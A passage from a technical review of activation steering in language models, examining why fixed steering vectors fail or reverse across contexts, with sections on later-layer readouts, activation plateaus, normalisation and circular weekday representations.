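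For the best-known result, Gao and colleagues recorded the steering strength at which the concept first appeared for each test question. They then measured the correlation, across pairs of questions, between the similarity of the difference vectors and the gap between the strengths. If similar difference vectors led to similar outcomes, this correlation would be clearly negative. It was −0.034, which was not statistically significant, and 0.019 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the difference vector, v_d, does not determine the sensitive sectors.

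This claim predicts a correlation near zero, but so do many other explanations. The later layers may respond differently to the same push for reasons that v_d does not reflect. Both measurements may also be noisy, since the first appearance of a concept depends on the wording of replies of at most 32 tokens. If only a tenth of the variation in each measurement were repeatable, a true correlation of −0.5 would show up as about −0.05. Fixed directions also imply that inputs with the same v_d have the same helpful side, so we might have expected the theory to produce some correlation.

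The axis is also uncertain. For a test input, Gao and colleagues estimate v_d from the difference between a prompt and the same prompt with an added instruction to include the concept. That difference can contain traces of the instruction, so the estimate can be confounded here too. Many different fluent replies could express the concept, and each would give a somewhat different axis.

### Geometry or imperfect vectors?

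In Gao and colleagues' theory, each input has its own axis, so no single vector can steer every input well. A vector along an input's axis would steer that input well, and a fixed vector fails because it deviates from this axis. Gao and colleagues blame geometry rather than imperfect vectors, but their theory implies that a fixed vector is imperfect for the inputs it fails to steer.

This would be an important limit on fixed vectors, but the evidence does not distinguish it from ordinary estimation errors. Although Gao and colleagues found similar patterns with four ways of making a vector, two of them (averaging the differences between pairs and subtracting one group's average from the other's) always give the same vector for paired data. All four also used activations from the same token in the same texts, so they would share any confounds. In Ye and colleagues' tests, changing the source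 of the activations made a large difference.

Gao and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework that cannot be verified directly, because the true concept directions in a language model are unknown.

### Synthetic data with known overlap

Artificial data avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the directions. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated activations with 512 to 5,120 dimensions and up to 100 times as many features as dimensions. They capped the overlap between features at values from 0.04 to 0.24. Each activation contained one target feature and 20 to 120 background features. The target's average value was higher in the positive examples than in the negative ones, while the background features had the same distribution in both.

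From 400 pairs, they computed a mean-difference vector and its cosine with the true target direction. They wanted to know why the separation between positive and negative examples predicts how well steering works in real models. Over 6,000 runs, they compared a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared distance between the group averages by the spread within the groups, with three properties of the artificial data:

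| Property | Rank correlation with signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Cosine between the estimated and true directions | 0.91 |
| Number of active background features | −0.33 |
| Largest overlap between features | −0.01 |

Good separation therefore indicated that the experimenter had found the right direction, but it carried almost no information about overlap. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that separation predicts steering in real models for the same reason. This makes poorly estimated directions a more likely explanation than overlap for why some concepts steer better than others.

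But the design made it hard for overlap to affect the results. The background features were equally common in both groups, so their average contributions cancelled in the subtraction and left only noise, however much they overlapped with the target. A confound such as formality would not have cancelled. The artificial data also had no later layers and no output, so Bhattarai and Alhanai could measure how well they recovered a direction but not the effect of steering along it. In the example of three vectors in the plane, by contrast, the experimenter already has the exact direction, and interference occurs after adding it.

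## Later layers that read a direction differently in each context

In the example with three concepts in a plane, steering reversed because the concepts' directions overlapped. Steering can also reverse without overlap if later layers use a concept's direction differently depending on the rest of the text.

### A concept multiplied by its context

Suppose an activation has two perpendicular coordinates, c and g, and the later layers output their product, c·g, as the log-odds that the next word is "happy" rather than "unhappy". Say c measures how hot the weather is in a story, and g is +1 if the main character likes heat and −1 if not. A probe with weights (1, 0) recovers c exactly in every context. If the share of characters who like heat is the same in hot and cold stories, the mean-difference vector also points exactly along c. As with the function xy earlier, adding (1, 0) changes the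 output by g, so steering raises the log-odds by 1 when the character likes heat and lowers them by 1 otherwise. If a quarter of the characters dislike heat, the average effect is +0.5, and steering reverses on 25% of inputs. A more accurate vector would not prevent these reversals, because this one already points exactly along c.

Transformers can compute products like this. In many current models, the MLP, which is the second part of each layer, multiplies one linear projection of the activation by a non-linear function of another. If the model then writes c·g back into the residual stream along a separate direction, steering along that direction at a later layer would make every character happier. An experimenter could therefore find a behaviour impossible to steer at one layer but easy a few layers later.

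This model is still working correctly when steering reverses. Hotter weather makes some characters unhappy, and rewriting the story to be hotter would have the same effect. The experimenter has steered heat but scored happiness. If the displacement version of the hypothesis were exactly true, every reversal at α = 1 would happen for this reason, because the steered activation would equal the activation of a real text that contains the concept. Later layers can mishandle a steered activation that they would handle correctly in real text only if the concept changes something in real text that the vector does not change.

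### Three factors in the effect of a small push

Shafran and Geva, in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small push into three factors. Let r_y be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others, so that the concept's probability is P = Σ r_y p_y. Adding a small vector v changes the logits by u = Jv, where J is the Jacobian from this activation to the logits. The softmax turns this into a change in each token's probability:

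Δp_y ≈ p_y(u_y − ū), where ū = Σ p_k u_k.

A token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average, ū. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives

ΔP ≈ Σ p_y r_y(u_y − ū) = Cov(r, u),

which is the covariance of r and u when each token counts in proportion to its probability. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

ΔP ≈ sd(u) × sd(r) × corr(r, u).

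Shafran and Geva call sd(u) the capacity. It is large if the push changes the logits of plausible tokens by different amounts, and zero if the push has no effect on later layers. The responsiveness, sd(r), equals √(P(1 − P)), so it depends only on how likely the concept already is. The alignment, corr(r, u), is positive if the logits that rise most belong to the concept's tokens. Standard deviations cannot be negative, so a small push can make the concept less likely only if the alignment is negative.

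Alignment can change sign even when the later layers respond to the vector the same way in every context. Suppose steering with the vector raises the logit of the concept's token by 1 and a rival token's by 3, and leaves a neutral token's unchanged.

| Probabilities (concept, rival, neutral) | Average rise ū | ΔP per unit of push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 × (1 − 1.4) = −0.20 |

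The concept loses probability wherever the rival is plausible. A reversal in its probability is therefore weaker evidence of a context-dependent readout than a reversal in the log-odds between two given tokens, the measure Tan and colleagues used.

### Contexts that leave little room for the concept

The same change in a token's logit can change its probability by different amounts, so a uniform effect can look uneven. If a concept's token has a probability of 0.5, adding 2 to its logit raises the probability to 0.88. If the token starts at 0.001, the same addition raises it only to about 0.007. The log-odds rise by 2 in both cases, so an experimenter who measures log-odds would see equal effects.

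Shafran and Geva examined this in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They took 50 concepts from the AxBench list and 304 neutral openings, such as "The answer depends on". For each opening, GPT-4.1 mini wrote one ordinary continuation and one for each concept. They counted a token as expressing a concept if it occurred in that concept's continuations and in none of the ordinary ones.

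At strengths that kept the text reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5% of the vocabulary. Random vectors gave the same pattern, which suggests that the limit comes from the context rather than the choice of vector. The limit still leaves room for many tokens, because 2.5% of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens is about 6,400.

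### How few directions matter

Shafran and Geva measure the capacity of a push v as √(vᵀGv), where G = JᵀFJ and F is the covariance matrix of the softmax. They summarize the eigenvalues λᵢ of G with the effective number of sensitive directions, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero.

The median effective number of directions ranged from 23 (Qwen) to 47 (Llama), or about 1% of the dimensions. Some of this concentration would occur whatever the later layers do, because if only 20 tokens are plausible, their relative logits can change in only 19 independent ways. But the effective number rose from 8–13 at the earliest layers tested to 37–97 at the latest. The plausible tokens are the same wherever one intervenes, so the layers in between must also be discarding most of the possible changes.

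Mean-difference vectors had about 90% more capacity than random directions, and linear probes had about 38% more. Shafran and Geva used this result to build "causal probes". They averaged G over many texts, kept the 128 directions with the largest eigenvalues, and trained a probe restricted to them. Median steering scores rose by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

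Causal probes often steered about as well as the mean difference. Their improvement over ordinary probes supports the earlier conclusion that ordinary probes make poor steering vectors, but it doesn't show that adapting to the context helps, because a causal probe is still one fixed direction. A subspace averaged over many texts was enough to produce the improvement, which shows that contexts share some of their sensitive directions.

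### The best direction changes with the context

The alignment results are a more serious problem for fixed steering vectors. At each activation, Shafran and Geva computed the direction that best promotes the concept's tokens there. They did this at up to 16 positions in each of eight neutral texts and compared the directions between contexts.

In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were almost orthogonal. In deeper layers they became more similar to each other, and more similar than the best directions for different concepts, but in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. Different directions could still have had the same effect, so Shafran and Geva also tested each direction in another context. The transferred direction achieved less than 10% of the alignment of the best direction found in the new context in early layers, and at most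 40% in later layers.

They then tested ordinary mean-difference vectors on 16,000 web texts and sorted the cases by whether capacity, responsiveness and alignment were each in the top or bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three were high, steering's gain in the concept's probability was 84% smaller when only capacity was low and 95% smaller when only responsiveness was low. When only alignment was low, steering made the concept less likely.

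The formula guarantees that a small push has a negative effect when alignment is negative, so this reversal doesn't independently confirm the theory. The discovery is that vectors made by the standard method had negative alignment in so many ordinary texts. Tan and colleagues and Braun also found reversals, using different models, concepts and scores.

Two features of the method probably exaggerate how much the best direction moves. First, the computation weights tokens by their current probability. If "glad" and "sad" are the plausible words in one context and "sunny" and "wet" in another, the best direction will separate a different pair of words in each, even if the later layers work identically. Second, the lists of concept tokens are crude. They include any incidental word that appeared in a concept's continuations but not in the ordinary ones, and which of these words are plausible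 varies by context.

In an example from the same study, the same vector has quite different effects depending on where in the prompt it is added. This example is harder to dismiss because the concept's token and the output stay the same. The prompt is "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", and the experimenter adds a vector for green at one position at a time. Capacity is highest at the final position, but alignment there is only 0.14. At the earlier word "green", alignment is 0.88, and adding the vector has 3.2 times as much effect on the probability that the model answers "green".

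Shafran and Geva steered only the quarter of positions with the largest predicted effect. This beat steering at randomly chosen positions in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average. They used the same vector throughout, so the gain came entirely from the choice of positions.

### Regions where small pushes do nothing

The results so far concern small pushes, but a model can respond very unevenly to larger ones. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated early activations of GPT-2 small in random directions while keeping their length constant. The model's output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. They call this flat region around a real activation a plateau. When they started from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change immediately. A perpendicular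 steering vector would have to be 0.84 times as long as the activation to rotate it by 40°, since tan 40° ≈ 0.84.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved from one prompt's activation to another's in 50 equal steps. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The output stayed close to the first prompt's output at first, then jumped to near the second's and stayed there. For two prompts with similar meanings, which differed only in "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. The same pattern appeared in several families of models, but not in Gemma.

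A plateau can make steering fail on some inputs even if the vector is exact and its effect always has the right sign. Suppose the output switches to the target behaviour once an activation's projection on v passes 5. If α = 2 and v has length 1, steering adds 2 to the projection. The output then switches for an input whose projection starts at 4, but not for one that starts at 1. The average effect is positive, but whether a given input responds depends on how far its projection is from the threshold. An experimenter who tried only small values of α might wrongly conclude that the direction has no effect on the output.

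Plateaus are compatible with linear features. Heimersheim and Mendel proposed that models correct small errors caused by superposition. On their account, a random push has little effect because it spreads over thousands of features and changes each by too little to cross a threshold. A simpler explanation is that a well-trained model should not be very sensitive to small variations in ordinary inputs, and most random directions matter little to it. Heimersheim and Mendel also found that pushes towards other real activations left the plateau sooner than random ones. Heimersheim later became less confident in that result, because a better baseline might explain much of the difference.

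In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the flat parts flatter and the jump steeper. Holding the attention outputs constant hardly changed the curves, but holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus. The MLPs' Jacobians were also largest at the boundaries. The effect therefore appears to come from the MLPs, the same components that can multiply c by g.

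Plateaus are in some tension with the results on capacity. Shafran and Geva found that the Jacobian at the starting activation predicted the size of the output change well for strengths from 0.3 to 128, yet a Jacobian measured in the middle of a plateau could not predict a jump at its edge. The choice of layer and model may explain part of the discrepancy. Plateaus are sharpest when many layers follow the intervention, and Shafran and Geva started a fifth of the way through the network. One of their four models was Gemma.

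Steered activations may not behave like real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder features and found no plateaus around them like those around real activations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that models separate regions of natural activations from one another, while synthetic activations generally fall in one shared region. Adding a large vector to a real activation also produces a synthetic one. If the result lies outside the regions of natural activations, later layers may respond to the vector differently from how they respond to the concept in real text.

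### Normalisation

In most current models, each part of a layer divides the activation by its length (more exactly, by the root mean square of its entries) before using it. The effect of a fixed vector therefore depends on how long the activation already is. If the vector has length α and is perpendicular to an activation h, then after the division its share of the result is

α / √(|h|² + α²).

| Length of vector | Share if \|h\| = 10 | Share if \|h\| = 20 |
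|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

A short vector has about half as much effect on an activation that is twice as long. With a very long vector, the vector's share approaches 1 in both cases, so lengthening it further adds almost nothing. The original content of the activation also shrinks. For the shorter activation in the bottom row, it falls to about a fifth of its normal size, which would help explain why large multipliers damage text.

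Normalisation alone cannot make a push along v lower the activation's projection on v, so it explains uneven and saturating effects better than reversals. Plateaus don't seem to require normalisation either. Shinkle and Heimersheim found almost identical curves in a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had modified to remove it. However, that version was first trained with normalisation, so its MLPs may now do what normalisation did.

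### Layers that undo a change

Later layers may also cancel part of what the experimenter adds. If each layer removed 20% of a change, only 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, would remain after 20 layers. If later layers do cancel changes this way, steering should be weak when many layers follow the intervention and stronger near the last layer. Billa found this pattern for the change from "London" to "Paris".

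In Shinkle and Heimersheim's experiment, activations that started at even intervals between those of two prompts ended up clustered around one or the other. This clustering may not be compensation, because they measured each activation's distance from one prompt as a share of its total distance from both. That share can shrink because a layer cancels the change, or because the layer pushes the two prompts' activations further apart and leaves the change as it was. Measuring the absolute size of the change along v at each later layer would distinguish these cases.

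Compensation is a less convincing explanation for reversals, because later layers would have to remove more than the experimenter added, and only on some inputs.

The work of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggests that much of the variation between contexts is harmless. When they perturbed 30 different activations, the overall size of the response varied greatly between activations, but it rose or fell together for all directions. Their gender and wealth directions had more effect than the typical random direction at every angle for at least 63% of the activations. A shared change in sensitivity makes steering stronger in some contexts and weaker in others, but it cannot reverse the effect.

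### Choosing a vector for each input

If the best direction depends on the context, choosing it separately for each input should help. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for attention head outputs in *IDEEA*. They divided the activations of positive and negative examples separately into two to six clusters each, then paired positive clusters with negative ones so that the vectors between them pointed in similar directions. For each new input, the method adds the vector that best matches the current activation. Across six models, it improved the combined rate of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by an average of 9.9% over the best fixed-direction method.

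The result is evidence that one average direction loses something, but it doesn't show why. If "truthfulness" covers several linear concepts, clustering would separate them and steering would improve. Steering would also improve if truthfulness were one linear concept that later layers used differently in each region, or if the concept lay along a curve. Some of the gain may also come from having an extra setting to tune, the number of clusters.

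*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) replaces added vectors with small trained changes to the matrices that attention heads use to compare tokens and move information between them. The changes are the same for every input, but their effect on the activations depends on the text. Trained once on preferences about many concepts, the method also worked on concepts outside its training data. On AxBench, it scored 1.55 out of 2 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.32 for prompting.

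Jafari and colleagues also compared the average change their method makes to activations with the mean-difference vector for the same concept. The cosine similarity between the two varied by concept. They caution that a low similarity does not rule out some other fixed direction. A high similarity would not rule out context dependence either, because averaging over texts hides how the change differs from one text to another.

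Neither method's results show whether fixed directions can work, because both methods are more flexible than a single vector and should score at least as well if trained well. In the weather example, an input-dependent method could add heat for characters who like it and remove heat for the others. It would beat every fixed vector along c, even though the model stores the weather along a single direction.

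### The geometry of softmax

We can derive how the best direction should change with the context in one place, the final activation, which the model combines with the token vectors to get its logits. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) assume that a linear probe β gives the right probability of a concept at every activation, and ask how to change the probe's score while disturbing the output distribution as little as possible.

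Adding β itself is generally wrong, for the reason Yao and colleagues gave: β measures activations and is not a displacement. Park, Nief and colleagues prove that the best path moves the average token vector, weighted by the current probabilities, along β. They call this dual steering. For a small step Δh, it requires

Cov(h) Δh = εβ,

where ε is a small number and Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors under the model's current probabilities. Suppose β = (1, 1). In a context where the covariance matrix is the identity, the best step is along (1, 1). In a context where it has 4 and 0.25 on the diagonal, the best step is along (0.25, 4), which is 41° away.

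The earlier theory of Park, Choe and Veitch used one covariance matrix for the whole vocabulary, but here the matrix changes with the context, and so does the steering direction. Shafran and Geva's matrix G equals this context-dependent covariance at this point in the network, so even a perfectly linear concept would produce some of the variation they found in late layers.

Park, Nief and colleagues take the context "He is my" and steer from male to female. Ideally, probability moves from "father" to "mother" while the probability of "friend" stays the same. But adding the probe vector directly can give much of the probability to "friend" along the way. They also show that a point halfway along a straight line between two activations favours words plausible in both contexts, which are often neutral. In Gemma 3 4B and in an image-and-text model, dual steering preserved unrelated parts of the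 distribution better than direct addition did when both methods made the target concept equally likely.

However, adding the vector directly did make the target concept more likely in these tests, and the side effects were often small when the vector was a mean difference. The geometry of softmax therefore explains why adding a fixed vector can disturb other words, but not why it would make its own concept less likely. Park, Nief and colleagues tested only the final layer and left open how this geometry affects earlier layers.

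### Can a concept be linear without one steering direction?

A fixed direction can still work even if the most effective direction for a concept is almost orthogonal from one context to the next. Suppose the output's gradient is (1, 3, 0) in one context and (1, 0, 3) in another. The cosine between these gradients is only 0.1, yet adding (1, 0, 0) raises the output by 1 in both contexts. The fixed direction is less efficient, since a push of the same length along the locally best direction would raise the output by about 3.2.

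If the best directions in many contexts have an average cosine of ρ with one another, their mean direction has an average cosine of about √ρ with each of them. That is 0.45 for ρ = 0.2, roughly the highest value for most of Shafran and Geva's models, and 0.1 for ρ = 0.01. A common direction could therefore work fairly well in late layers, but in early ones it would need a push about ten times as long as one along the local direction, which might well damage the text. These figures are only a rough guide because Shafran and Geva's directions maximize alignment, not the total effect. They are also averages, so steering could still reverse in some contexts.

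A defender of the hypothesis can give up the claim that one direction works for steering in every context and keep the claim that a concept is linearly decodable. Shafran and Geva's probes support this, detecting the concepts with a median accuracy of 93.8% in the same models where the best steering direction kept changing. Universality fails, and it is one of the properties that Braun already doubted most features have.

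A critic can object that this preserves too little of the hypothesis, because a probe may find information that the model never uses, and such information is not the model's representation of anything. The objection is strong when steering along the direction has no effect in any context. But causal probes, which use only directions to which the output is sensitive, still detected the concepts with 90.4% accuracy. For these concepts, at least, the decodable information does not lie wholly in directions that the later layers ignore.

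The objection is weaker when the effect varies across contexts. In the weather example, the model uses c on every input, and changing c always changes the output. Some characters dislike heat, but that would be an odd reason to say that the model does not represent the weather.

We could describe that model as storing the weather linearly and using it differently in each context, or we could say that the relevant concept is whether the weather suits the character. This second concept is c·g, which is not linear in the activation, and the output depends on it in the same way on every input. Both descriptions fit the same activations and outputs, so a failure to steer is not evidence for one over the other until the experimenter has said which concept the vector was meant to change.

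Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis should care more about whether anyone can work out how the effect of steering depends on context. If a few features of the context predict where steering will reverse, the claim that the concept is a direction still helps to explain the model's behaviour. If researchers can predict the sign of the effect only by running the remaining layers, knowing the direction lets them detect the concept but doesn't help them much in changing it.

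## Curved and multi-dimensional features

We can sometimes work out how a steering vector's effect depends on the context from the way the model arranges a concept's values. For example, several language models place the days of the week on a circle, so a vector that moves one day forward along the circle moves another day back.

### Three departures from a single direction

Some concepts need a flat subspace of several dimensions, which subspace versions of the hypothesis allow. A location has a latitude and a longitude, so a single direction can't represent every location. But if a model stores locations like points on a flat map, every point on a straight line between two cities is still a location, and a vector that means "further north" in one place means the same everywhere.

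The values of other concepts lie on a curve inside such a subspace. Researchers call a curve or surface like this a representation manifold. If the days of the week form a circle, most points in the plane containing the circle do not represent days. A straight line between two days leaves the circle and passes through activations that may not represent anything.

A network can also use the length of a vector to store information, as Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) reported in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations*. Suppose a network stores a sequence of two tokens by adding the first token's vector to a tenth of the second token's vector, with A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). Then BB is (0, 1.1), BA is (0.1, 1) and AB is (1, 0.1). Adding α(0.1, −0.1) to BB gives BA when α = 1 and AB when α = 10, so α determines which token changes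 even though the direction is the same. When α = 5, the result is (0.5, 0.6), which is not any of the four possible sequences.

If a language model stored a behaviour this way, a steering vector could have the intended effect at one strength and a different effect at another. But the steering failures come from transformers, so the result on recurrent networks shows only that trained networks can store information this way.

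### Features that cannot be split

A plane might just contain two unrelated one-dimensional features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that excludes this case. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two groups, a and b, that are either statistically independent or never active on the same input. Independence means that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), which is roughly true of latitude and longitude. A feature whose groups are never active together is a mixture, as with separate directions for different breeds of dog. Any other feature is irreducible.

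Four equally likely points at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) form a ring that is just two yes-or-no features. Rotating the points by 45° puts them at the corners of an upright square, (±0.71, ±0.71), where the two coordinates are independent. Seven equally likely points on a circle cannot be split in this way. Independent coordinates would arrange them in a grid, and since seven is prime, the only possible grid is a single line of seven, but no line contains more than two of the points. For the same reason, they are also a poor fit for a mixture.

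Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close they come. To look for irreducible features, they grouped similar sparse autoencoder directions into clusters and scored each cluster. In GPT-2, they had already found circles for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century by eye, and these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 clusters. They found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether such features are rare or the search missed them.

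They then tested whether larger models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". There were 49 prompts for weekdays and 144 for months. Mistral 7B completed 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B completed 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 of the weekday prompts right, about as many as by guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to use it for this task.

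Engels and colleagues used a linear probe to find the circle in activations at the day or month token. For each prompt, they moved the activation to the position of a different day or month on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day or month information to the last token. They also tried positions from the circle's centre out to twice its radius in an early layer of Mistral, and the model's answer depended mainly on the angle around the circle.

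These interventions work because they set a position. The displacement needed to reach a given day depends on the starting day, but an ordinary steering vector adds the same displacement every time.

### What a fixed vector does on a circle

If the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and neighbouring days 51.4° apart, Thursday is 154.3° from Monday. The midpoint of the straight line between them is therefore only cos(77.1°) ≈ 0.22 from the centre, so steering halfway from Monday to Thursday loses most of the information about which day it is.

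The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). The table shows the result of adding this vector to each day. A positive turn is towards the next day.

| Starting day | Turn | Distance from centre afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +51° | 0.25 |
| Monday | +51° | 1.00 |
| Tuesday | +30° | 1.58 |
| Wednesday | +6° | 1.86 |
| Thursday | −18° | 1.76 |
| Friday | −41° | 1.32 |
| Saturday | −59° | 0.63 |

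If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, adding the Monday-to-Tuesday difference vector to Thursday should rotate it forward by 51°, to Friday, but instead rotates it back by 18°. The same vector also moves Friday and Saturday backward. Averaging over more days does not help. The seven steps from each day to the next form a closed loop and sum to zero, so the mean-difference vector for "one day later" is zero.

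Steering towards a particular day is easier. Adding three times the vector from the centre to Friday moves any day to within 20° of Friday, which is less than half the angle between neighbouring days. If the later layers depend only on the angle, a fixed vector can therefore turn every day into Friday, even though the result does not land exactly on Friday's position. However, the activation ends up between 2.1 and 4 times as far from the centre as a real day. This is beyond the range that Engels and colleagues tested, and such a large change might damage the text.

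When a feature is circular, like the days of the week, a fixed vector fails to make a relative change ("one day later") but may still work for setting a target value ("make it Friday"). Most steering vectors are meant to set a target, such as making a reply more sycophantic whatever it would have been.

### Steering along the curve

If steering in a straight line leaves the circle, an experimenter can try steering along the circle instead. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks that involved counting forward in weekdays, months, letters or ages. They recorded activations from layer 28 of 32 at the last token before the answer. They reduced these to the 64 dimensions with the most variation, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and drew a smooth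 curve through the averages. The curve was a closed loop for weekdays and months, and open for letters and ages.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each point on it is a probability distribution over the possible answers and one category for all other tokens. The days also lie in order around this curve, which forms a loop, because a model that is nearly sure of Friday gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

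Wurgaft and colleagues then moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, in a straight line or along the curve. On the curved path from Tuesday to Friday, the most likely answer would change to Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday. On straight paths, probability jumped between answers that were not neighbours. Near the middle of these paths, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

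To measure how natural the outputs were, they calculated the distance from each output distribution p to the nearest distribution q on the output curve:

D(p, q) = −ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The distance is zero if p and q are the same. If p is half Tuesday and half Friday, and q is 90% Tuesday and 10% Wednesday, the distance is −ln √0.45 ≈ 0.40. The naturalness score adds up these distances along the path, so a lower score is better.

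They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search started from a straight line and did not use the activation curve. If the model uses that curve, the resulting path should bend towards it. The last two columns of the table show how closely the path fits the activation curve, where 1 is a perfect fit.

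| Task | Naturalness, straight path | Naturalness, curved path | Fit, straight line | Fit, path found from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Curved steering was, on average, about 2.8 times as natural as linear steering. In another task, the model learned a 5 × 5 grid of words from the prompt. Moving along one dimension of a surface fitted to the grid changed the model's position in that dimension and barely changed its position in the other.

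The comparison between straight and curved steering is not entirely fair. On the straight path, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation, but on the curved path they replaced only the 64 dimensions and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Some of the unnatural outputs on the straight path may come from losing that other information. The reverse experiment is better evidence because both curves came from unsteered runs and the search could have produced a path of any shape.

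Both kinds of path also start and end at the same averages. Adding the full vector from Tuesday to Friday leads to Friday either way, so the scores measure only the intermediate steps. Differences in those steps explain why a steering vector might give strange results at half strength, but not why a vector at full strength would push some inputs the wrong way, because Wurgaft and colleagues chose a new path for every pair of starting and target values.

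### Seven states or a continuous ring

A smooth curve through seven points does not show that the model uses the points in between. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether it does so for weekdays and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle.

They fitted the same kind of closed curve, but in layer 2, at the weekday token of sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." When they moved the activation around the curve in equal steps, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Earlier work had found the same plateau pattern between pairs of prompts. The plateaus also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

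The strength of the pattern depends on the measurement. The later layers of Llama 3.1 8B were 3.7 times as sensitive to small pushes along the curve at points between the days as at the days themselves, but only 1.12 times as sensitive when averaged over all directions. In GPT-2 XL, the ratio was 1.34 along the curve and close to 1 averaged over all directions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the regions where real activations lie.

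Gupta and colleagues therefore looked for something the model might store between the days. Time of day is an obvious candidate, since late on Monday is close to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day's activation slightly towards the previous and next day. Gupta and colleagues found these shifts too, but they were at most 6.3° for clock times, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Weather phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. About 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane.

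To check whether the small shifts matter, they steered prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the hour the model predicted. Moving the weekday activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also took the average difference between activations for late and early times, removed the part along the curve, and pushed the activation the same distance in the remaining direction. This changed the prediction by 1.1 hours towards late or 1.8 hours towards early. So the model stores the time of day at the weekday token in a direction separate from the curve, and ordinary straight-line steering works on it.

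Activations did not fill the gaps either when a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". They stayed close to one day's spoke and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even.

Gupta and colleagues also collected about 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. Activations for the same day were widely scattered. The researchers then swapped the final word of each excerpt for each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. This reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 times the radius of the ring and left seven distinct clusters. The context had mostly shifted all seven days together, without rotating the ring. The displacement from Monday to Tuesday is therefore roughly the same in every context, which supports one linear version of the hypothesis.

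The two studies disagree about whether moving along the weekday curve changes the model's idea of the day continuously. Their experiments differ in several ways:

| | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Weekday arithmetic | Ordinary sentences that mention a day |
| Steered token | Last token before the answer | The weekday itself |
| Steered layer | 28 | 2 |
| Probability that the next token is a weekday | 0.74 | 0.02 |
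| Output along the curve | Changes smoothly | Changes in seven steps |

The prompts are not the main cause of the conflict, since Gupta and colleagues used the arithmetic prompts and got both steps at the weekday token in layer 2 and a smooth change at the answer position in layer 28. Both studies' measurements can therefore be right, and the conflict is over what a smooth change means. The layer 28 activation is so close to the output that changing it gradually is likely to change the probabilities gradually, whether or not the points in between represent anything.

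It is harder to tell whether the token or the layer makes the difference, because the two have to change together. In layer 2, the last token does not yet contain the answer, and by layer 22, changing the weekday token no longer affects the answer.

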